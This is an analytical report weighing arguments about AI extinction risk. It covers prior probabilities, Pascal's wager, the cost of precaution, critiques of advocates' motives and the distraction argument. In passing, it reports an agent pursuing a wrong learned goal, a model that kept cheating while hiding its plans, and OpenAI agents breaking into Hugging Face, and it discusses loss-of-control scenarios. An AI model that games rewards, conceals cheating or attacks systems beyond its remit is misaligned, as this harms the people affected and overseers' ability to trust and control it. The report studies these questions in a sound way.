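An extraordinary claim is one with very low starting odds, and someone has to say what those odds are. If a claim starts at odds of one to a million, bringing them to even takes evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. At starting odds of one to twenty, the evidence only has to be twenty times more likely.

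Alexander shows how hard it is to choose a starting probability for an AI catastrophe in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. A skeptic can point out that people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, so the probability is about zero. A pessimist can answer that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, so the probability is about 100 percent. Alexander calls this game "reference class tennis" and doesn't think anyone can win it.

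Neither comparison is very good. Some of those early species probably evolved into their successors rather than being exterminated. The inventions don't support a figure near zero either. A rough rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that something that has never happened in *n* tries will happen on the next one at 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 1 percent after a hundred harmless inventions. Counting more inventions would lower the figure, but the count could never include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

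Pinker has a better reason to start with a low probability. In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that people who worry about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do deserve suspicion, because six steps that are each 50 percent likely, given the ones before, have a combined probability of only 1.6 percent. But at 80 percent each, the combined probability is 26 percent, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how likely the conclusion is. Carlsmith's estimate already multiplies the steps together, so a critic has to say which of them is weak.

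### "Thin" and "nonexistent"

Nobody could have evidence of an AI causing human extinction before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, grant that it may be too late by the time concrete evidence of such a risk appears. But people can find evidence beforehand for the steps that lead there. Some already exists, such as the agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward and the model that kept cheating after it stopped mentioning its plans. This evidence can fairly be called "thin", but not "nonexistent". Bender and colleagues nevertheless quoted the line again in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

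"No evidence" can mean that people looked and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people. They were right that nobody had published a study of the question.

Barnett and his coauthors make the complaint about evidence much more precisely in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They examine the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences. By their count, the chapter has about 800 words of fictional dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but "effectively zero empirical research". They argue that since the claim is about existing methods, existing models should provide evidence for it.

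Some people in the AI safety movement agree. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on one of the movement's forums, criticizes *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in story form that Alexander helped write. In one version of the story, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The post objects that a writer can always tell another story with a different ending. Unlike a general demand for extraordinary evidence, this objection addresses the merits, because it identifies a particular claim and the kind of evidence that would support it.

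### Asteroids and nuclear war

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". They define a risk as speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and if further observation or research could tell us.

Their example is YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless somebody intervened, its course already determined whether it would hit. The 2 percent reflected uncertainty in the astronomers' measurements, and better measurements settled the question. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, most of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, and better measurements can't remove it.

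By this definition, a speculative risk can be large. A 2 percent chance of an asteroid impact is a good reason to point more telescopes at the asteroid, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI. They think research can show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip maximizer hold for the systems companies are building. That the risk is speculative is therefore a reason to investigate it, but it isn't evidence of what the investigation will find.

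The comparison with YR4 has two weaknesses. First, the danger from AI depends partly on what companies do next year, unlike an asteroid's path, so some of the uncertainty is more like the uncertainty about nuclear war. Second, measuring the asteroid was harmless. If *AI Snake Oil* is right that nobody can be sure how to align a superintelligence until somebody builds one, the observation that settles the question could be the event people are worried about.

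### Probabilities without a method

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Induction estimates a probability from the record of similar events, as a car insurer does with past accidents. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these are little help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deduction calculates the probability from a reliable model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar at two-thirds because he has worked out what the man is looking for and where it might be. Astronomers come close to this when they estimate the risk from asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable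 model of technology and politics.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which varies widely from person to person. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent. The 75th-percentile estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters, and few people changed their minds.

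A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that one standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. The same method imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

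*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly on the grounds that they let people see who makes accurate predictions about AI. That is true of predictions about next year's models, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hundred million forecasts.

Pinker had made a simpler version of the objection in an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that a probability of .01 or .0001 for such an event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", since we can't replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. He thinks these estimates tend to be too high, because frightening events come easily to mind and because people take prophets of doom for serious thinkers.

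In November 2026 Pinker applied this to Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker jokes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and he links to a betting market. But the market's figure is also a probability for an event that can happen only once. Pinker could reply that there have been many nominations to learn from and that people who bet badly on one lose money, whereas nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct.

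These are strong reasons not to write "10 percent" into a law. They do not show that the risk is small, because they count equally against an estimate of 0.01 percent. Doing nothing also depends on a guess, even an unstated one, about how likely the disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor make such guesses themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her estimate of 15 percent optimistic, they answered that it was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction.

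Their best defense is the political principle that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, only those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. They apply it only to public policy and have no objection to forecasting by academics or companies. This is a serious argument about what governments may do, but it is weaker when the activity endangers people who never agreed to it, since reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe. Governments already require nuclear power stations to be licensed without waiting for a meltdown first.

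### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because a believer risks a few pleasures and might gain eternal happiness. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* uses the same structure to examine whether AI is too dangerous to create.

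In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow (2026) compares the argument for precaution to Pascal's wager after sharing a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion looking for a god in "the word-guessing program", that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants another $2–3 trillion, and that no amount of failure would show them that they should stop.

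This is a fair question for investors, but those trillions pay for building AI, and Bengio was asking for protection against it. A version of the question applies to safety work, because a year without a catastrophe could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never any danger. Pinker's example is the Y2K bug. The world spent about $100 billion fixing computers that might have failed on January 1, 2000, and programmers took credit when nothing happened, but nothing happened in countries that had barely prepared either. Countries couldn't be compared this way after human extinction, because no one would be left in any of them.

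Narayanan and Kapoor raise the mathematical worry. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, because it prevents every future life, then even a minuscule chance of it outweighs everything else. How much this matters depends on the chance. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by 8 billion:

| Probability that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
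| --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 800 million |
| 1 percent | 80 million |
| 0.38 percent (the forecasters' median) | 30 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 |

A 1 percent chance of human extinction is reason for concern without invoking infinities or future generations. At one in a trillion, the expected toll is less than a hundredth of one death, and only an enormous number of future people can make the risk look important. Ozy Brennan describes that kind of reasoning in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. A one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping a septillion future beings has an expected value of a thousand lives. But if chances that small count, so does the chance that human extinction would make room for a race of blissful and virtuous crabs, and the calculation no longer supports any particular action.

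Brennan, who puts the risk at perhaps 1 percent, points out that people who work on AI safety give figures like 10 or 50 percent, never one in a sextillion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests one in a million as a cautious limit above which the comparison with Pascal doesn't apply. Airlines train pilots for engine failures even though these cause fewer than one crash per million flights, and nobody dismisses that training as Pascalian.

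The dispute is therefore about the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 1 percent risk of global catastrophe would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they put so much effort into attacking the estimates. Doctorow puts the figure far lower because he believes current techniques will not lead to intelligence. That is an argument on the merits, but his case depends entirely on it, and the comparison with Pascal does not strengthen it.

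A better version of the charge considers how much an action would change the risk. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that the relevant number is the chance of making a difference, not the size of the danger. A law that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million lives in expectation. A donation that cut it by one in a trillion would save 0.008. So the charge is more plausible against some appeals to individuals than against proposals for governments.

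### What precaution costs

Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine, and his title refers to this fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, they would have no track record or theory to predict what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker, similarly argues that uncertainty about a risk is a further reason for concern.

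Arithmetic supports this up to a point. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent should act as if it were about 5 percent, because the higher figure dominates the average. If they give the higher figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, the average is 0.11 percent, still eleven times the lower estimate. A skeptic can therefore disregard the pessimists' estimates only if very confident that they are wrong.

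But precautions are uncertain too, which gives the skeptics a strong argument. Pinker notes that false alarms can be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist helped to set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and George W. Bush argued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by warning that the final proof might come as a mushroom cloud. Brennan gives examples on the other side, in which people used uncertainty as an excuse to delay action on climate change, acid rain and the ozone hole.

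Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point to proposals that would keep powerful AI models in few hands by requiring licenses or forbidding companies to publish their models. They argue that these restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. The restrictions would also leave many products dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all, and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study the dangers. As training became cheaper, enforcement would have to become more intrusive.

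The cost of a precaution determines how much proof it needs. Suppose a measure does harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. It is worth having if

probability of extinction × 0.1 × 8 billion > 100,000

which is true for any probability above one in 8,000. A cheap measure, such as making companies report accidents, would pass at a far lower probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures of that kind. A worldwide ban might need a much higher one.

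Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting who may have powerful AI makes catastrophe more likely. If they are right, no estimate of the danger, however high, can justify the restrictions. This is their best answer to people who say "better safe than sorry". But their belief is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation, with no track record or reliable model behind it, so it needs the same kind of support that they demand from people who predict extinction.

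## Motive critique: who promotes AI risk and why

When neither side can prove its case, people often look at who is making it. On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. He expected readers to suspect his motives and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) nevertheless argued that such stories generate press and impress investors, and *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argued that they advertise the technology's power.

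Skeptics who question the motives of people warning about AI may mean that those people are selling it, that they share a faith with the people selling it, that their ideas have ugly origins, or that they personally don't deserve to be believed. Evidence for one of these charges can count against another.

### Selling with fear

Doctorow gives the fullest account of the financial motive in an interview, Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). He argues that investors pay much more for shares in a growing company because a share is a claim on future earnings. If they pay $30 for each dollar of a growing company's yearly profit and $10 for each dollar of a mature one's, a company that stops growing loses two-thirds of its value even if its profit stays the same. It also can no longer use highly priced shares instead of cash to buy other companies. Companies that have run out of new customers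 therefore need to convince investors that they will grow again, and promising machines that replace workers is an excellent way to do that.

In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Doctorow calls Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, a gamble that investors would mistake an old carmaker for a technology company (p. 190, quoted in the review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*). According to the reviewer, warnings of catastrophe serve the same purpose. A machine that might kill everyone must be very capable, so the warnings support the belief that AI will keep improving and that employers should buy it now.

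*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) distinguishes this advertising story from two other commercial ones. Some critics say that companies want to distract people from nearer harms. The most popular story, according to Alexander, is regulatory capture, in which companies persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with such a dangerous product. Advertising has to leave customers feeling safe enough to buy, while capture has to frighten legislators enough to keep competitors out. A company could try both, but proof that it was doing one would not be proof that it was doing the other.

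Some skeptics reject the claim that warnings about AI risk are just marketing hype. David Karpf, a political scientist and a friend of Becker's, has no patience with the AI safety movement, but he says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the people giving the warnings believe them. He adds that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to believe the warnings too.

### Two sides of one coin

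Bender and Hanna's main charge, which doesn't require anyone to be lying, is that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin" (*The AI Con*, p. 138, quoted in Bender and colleagues' newsletter). They say both groups believe that AI is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people handle it correctly. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) traces this faith to technology companies, which cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and did it so well that they now seem to believe it themselves.

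The description fits the head of an AI company who warns about AI while building it. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they want governments to stop superintelligence. They agree with the companies that very powerful AI is possible, but opponents often share a premise, just as nuclear engineers and anti-nuclear campaigners agree that uranium atoms split. To show that the shared belief about AI is false, Bender and Hanna need evidence about AI, which they try to provide when they call chatbots autocomplete.

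### Descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the historical charge in their paper "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Bender and colleagues recommend the paper as background on AI doomerism. Karpf, in *Book Review*, praises *More Everything Forever* for introducing the same movements without exhausting readers.

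The ancestry is partly real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea with bad origins can still be sound. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to show that hiring software discriminates. Likewise, whether a machine would resist being switched off depends on the machine, not on who first raised the question.

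Where an idea comes from matters more for value judgments, because people absorb those from the movements they belong to and can't test them by experiment. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes failing to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. By that definition, people could live on Earth in peace and equality for a million years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. A reader who doesn't share the transhumanist ideal can reasonably reject that conclusion. Becker (p. 170) similarly objects to longtermists who would rather have a minuscule chance of saving 10⁵² future people than save a billion living ones.

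But people who aren't transhumanists can also object to being killed by AI. Arc's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats Torres's observation that Yudkowsky and Soares still think benevolent superintelligence might be feasible one day. Their hopes for that future have no bearing on whether a superintelligence built next year would be safe.

Grba also disputes the risk argument itself, because he sees no reason to believe that software pursuing a preset goal would invent the concept of domination and make that its ultimate purpose. Like Pinker, he rebuts the idea that a machine would want power for its own sake, which the risk argument doesn't assume.

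### Judging the person

This report relies mainly on reviews for Becker's personal criticisms. Wood says that *More Everything Forever* sets aside Bostrom's views on AI because Bostrom has made shocking statements about race and ability, and Elon Musk's because Musk is naive about making Mars habitable. Karpf says the book traces Ray Kurzweil's belief in a coming technological singularity to his father's early death. According to Karpf, Becker also criticizes the science, including Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, so the book doesn't rely on personal criticism alone.

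In 2025 Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". The headline implies that the two men are sincere but unknowingly help the companies they want to stop. Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, summarizes a conversation with Becker about the same book. They complain that it never properly defines intelligence, but their other complaints are about Yudkowsky. Becker compares the book's tone to that of a precocious teenager who never grew out of it, and Karpf says that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood.

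A person's history is relevant when it bears on the kind of claim they are making. Musk's optimism about Mars is a reason to distrust his dates for AI, since both are forecasts about difficult engineering. Bostrom's remarks about race have no such bearing on the paperclip maximizer, though they might reasonably affect whether anyone wants his advice on which future people matter. The best such evidence against Yudkowsky is his claim, recalled in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer warns that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right".

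### What a bad motive does to evidence

The odds rule from the discussion of extraordinary claims shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 19, and an AI researcher then warns that it is coming. If such a warning is three times likelier when the danger is real than when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 19:

3 ÷ (3 + 19) ≈ 14 percent

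Now suppose the reader learns that the researcher was paid to give the warning and would have given it whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so the odds are multiplied by 1 instead of 3 and stay at 1 to 19. The reader should go back to the original 5 percent, but not below it.

In most cases the reader can only suspect a bad motive. Say that an honest researcher would give a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, while a dishonest one always would. The effect of the warning then depends on how likely the researcher is to be dishonest:

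| Chance that the researcher is dishonest | How many times likelier the warning is if the danger is real | Belief after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 14 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 6.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.04 | 5.2 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 5 percent |

A warning could push belief *below* 5 percent only if people were less likely to give it when the danger was real. Tobacco companies knew that their product was deadly and kept quiet, and someone might argue that AI companies would do the same. But that theory would make a company's silence alarming, and it wouldn't apply to professors.

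The same arithmetic applies to the ideological charge. Two independent warnings of this kind from honest researchers would raise belief from 5 percent to 32 percent. If the second researcher is only repeating the first, belief stays at 14 percent. Karpf says practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. To the extent that this is true, a hundred worried members provide much less evidence than a hundred people who reached the conclusion separately.

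The motive critique doesn't apply to an argument that readers can check for themselves. Anyone with a computer can train an agent on CoinRun, move the coin, and see whether the agent still goes to it. Gallow and Thorstad found gaps in the case for instrumental convergence by examining its reasoning, and their objections don't depend on who funded it.

Readers can check much of the evidence about AI only in part and must take the rest on trust. METR's report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models rests partly on data that Anthropic redacted, so it is fair for readers to ask what the company gains from the conclusion. They don't have to trust OpenAI as much about the July break-in, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself.

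### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander first answers the commercial charge by saying that AI experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, who questioned 1,580 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. He describes the respondents as mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

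The 2023 survey had found less concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for that version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers.

Critics have accused these surveys of bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 questions were framed and discussed the influence of effective altruism. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every respondent answered more than one version of the question, and that the medians were always 5 or 10 percent. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who already feared AI. This precaution matters because people drawn by the topic can give much higher estimates. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave an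 average estimate of 50.5 percent before the talks.

In Grace's survey, researchers in industry and in academia both gave median risk estimates of at least 5 percent, which is hard to explain if companies invented the fear to sell products. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to be followers of an ideology built around such machines.

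Skeptics can still object that only 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and that AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, as Grace acknowledges. Respondents who have barely thought about the question are also not very informed, even if they are unbiased. Although the survey is poor evidence that the true risk is 5 or 10 percent, it is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond people with a product to sell.

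Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This also suggests that their warnings are not a sales tactic, since people trying to sell AI would be unlikely to want that.

### Warnings that came before the companies

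Alexander also relies on dates. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped AI organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

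This makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up the risk to sell Claude. Anthropic may still benefit commercially from talking about the risk now, even if he sincerely believes in it. Alexander's evidence also partly supports Bender and Hanna, because if the head of a leading AI company was discussing superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, then some of the people who build AI and some of the people who fear it do come from the same small circle.

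Several of the people warning about AI risk have given up or risked money to do so. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions at Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so a reader who discounted testimony strictly by financial interest would discount his the most.

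Finally, Alexander thinks a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". A drug company doesn't advertise a painkiller by saying it might kill every patient. But arms manufacturers do boast of how deadly their products are, so his argument from the dates is stronger.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

Yudkowsky and Soares respond on their book's website, under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that doing so seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They are happy for readers to be cynical about chief executives. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By their account, when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but left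 out extinction. The hearing was a very good opportunity to raise it if he was using the fear of extinction to capture regulators.

Their main reply is that none of this settles how intelligent machines would behave, because talking about a danger can be profitable whether or not the danger is real. That is correct, but it also limits what they can claim from their own list of eminent people who are worried. The list, on the same page, includes a Nobel laureate and the world's most cited living scientist. Those names are a good reason to examine the argument, but whether each step is sound doesn't depend on the eminence of the people worried or the greed of an executive.

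Doctorow accepts a similar principle in his Salon interview. He says it is a mistake to call AI inherently immoral because of its makers' personalities or its investors' motives, since that treats AI as an extraordinary technology. He doesn't apply the principle to danger, but it works equally well there, because the motives of people who call a technology dangerous don't make it harmless.

### Where motives are good evidence

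A company's interests are a good guide to which policies it will support. If a law required every AI developer to pay for a $50 million safety audit, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a startup with $20 million would go out of business. The large company might therefore welcome the law whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the United States, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they could sell on Sundays without competition. The bootleggers' profits gave legislators a reason to check who would gain from each clause of the law, but did not show that the Baptists were lying or that alcohol was harmless.

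Whether regulation would hurt the leading AI companies depends on the kind of regulation. After Coxon's resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems. A limit on how much computing power companies may use to make models more capable, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would cost the leading companies a great deal, while a licensing system that their rivals couldn't afford might cost them very little. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that licensing would concentrate power holds even if everyone who supports licensing is sincere.

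The profit motive can also make the danger greater. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* counts strong incentives to build and deploy powerful systems among its six premises. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* argues that an AI able to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so people might find it hard to make its owners unplug it. Doctorow describes companies that can't let investors see them stop growing. Such companies are the sort that would keep a profitable system running despite worrying signs, so his economics supports a premise of the argument he dismisses.

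### The same charge against the skeptics

Reassurance can serve commercial interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety with the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation.

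Johnston traces much of the activity to an overlapping network that includes the White House; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political campaigning; and advocacy groups such as Leading the Future, which has ties to the industry. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax. Many of these accounts, though close to the AI industry themselves, said that AI safety was a paid influence campaign, perhaps on behalf of large technology companies.

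Johnston searched for accounts promoting this view, so his sample can't show how much of the public's skepticism came from industry. A sudden increase after a famous resignation could be coordinated or spontaneous. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left, and he grants that well-funded groups are also promoting fears about AI.

His findings are no reason to think the skeptical authors are working for anyone. Several are among the industry's fiercest critics. They do have causes of their own. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) is looking for funders for an anti-TESCREAL institute and hopes to influence newly elected progressives in Congress. These aims don't make Torres's history wrong, just as Andreessen Horowitz's investments don't make Pinker wrong about evolution.

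### How much each book relies on motive

The estimates below are rough. They draw on contents pages, quoted passages and reviews, and they cover only each book's treatment of catastrophic risk.

| Book | Share that rests on motive | Basis for the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Most | The review quotes a brief argument about what chips and data can't do, surrounded by a long one about investors and employers. |
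| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | About half | The title of chapter 6 pairs doomers with boosters, and the coin passage is about their shared beliefs. The rest disputes the evidence and the technology. |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | A third to a half | Karpf describes a mixture of portraits and scientific argument. Most of Wood's complaints are about the arguments. |
| Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | Little | He suggests that people project a taste for dominance onto machines, but mostly argues about intelligence and engineering. |
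| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | Little | The sections of chapter 5 cover expert opinion, the pace of progress, rogue AI and a global ban. |
| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | Little | He criticizes hype, but his main case concerns kinds of inference. |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | Very little | Their case is mathematical. |

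## Present harms: whether future risk distracts from current ones

A reader can accept that people who warn about AI are sincere and still wish they would talk about the harms AI already causes. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna want to "redirect attention away from speculative risks" and toward those harms, a line Wink quotes in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*. Branko Marcetic made the same appeal in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

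### The harms in the books

Narayanan and Kapoor put failed predictive software first. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool from the company Epic that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its successes in testing were cases a doctor had already spotted.

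Bender and Hanna put labor, bias and surveillance first. They think AI will seldom replace people's jobs but will make them "a lot shittier". According to Wink's notes, one of their examples is a Palestinian construction worker whom Israeli police arrested in 2017. He had posted a photo of himself with a friendly greeting in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Reportedly, no Arabic-speaking officer checked the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

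Doctorow puts his reverse centaurs first. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, quotes a passage from page 11 in which Doctorow argues that people who love AI tools chose them, while people who find them worse than useless had them imposed. One of his reverse centaurs is a junior employee whose main job is to take the blame when the AI gets something wrong.

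None of these harms requires a superintelligence, and the sepsis tool and the translation did harm because the software worked badly. People can care about them without refuting the risk argument. The distraction argument is the further claim that talking about extinction makes these harms harder to fix.

### The argument in steps

Critics usually make this claim in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild it from editorials, interviews and blog posts as two premises and a conclusion:

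1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies steer public discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
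3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Some of the money could also go toward fixing present harms. |
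| Executives dominate the debate | They are prominent, but executives have long been prominent in other industries, where they usually play risks down. |
| Companies steer discussion toward the future | There is little evidence of this. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

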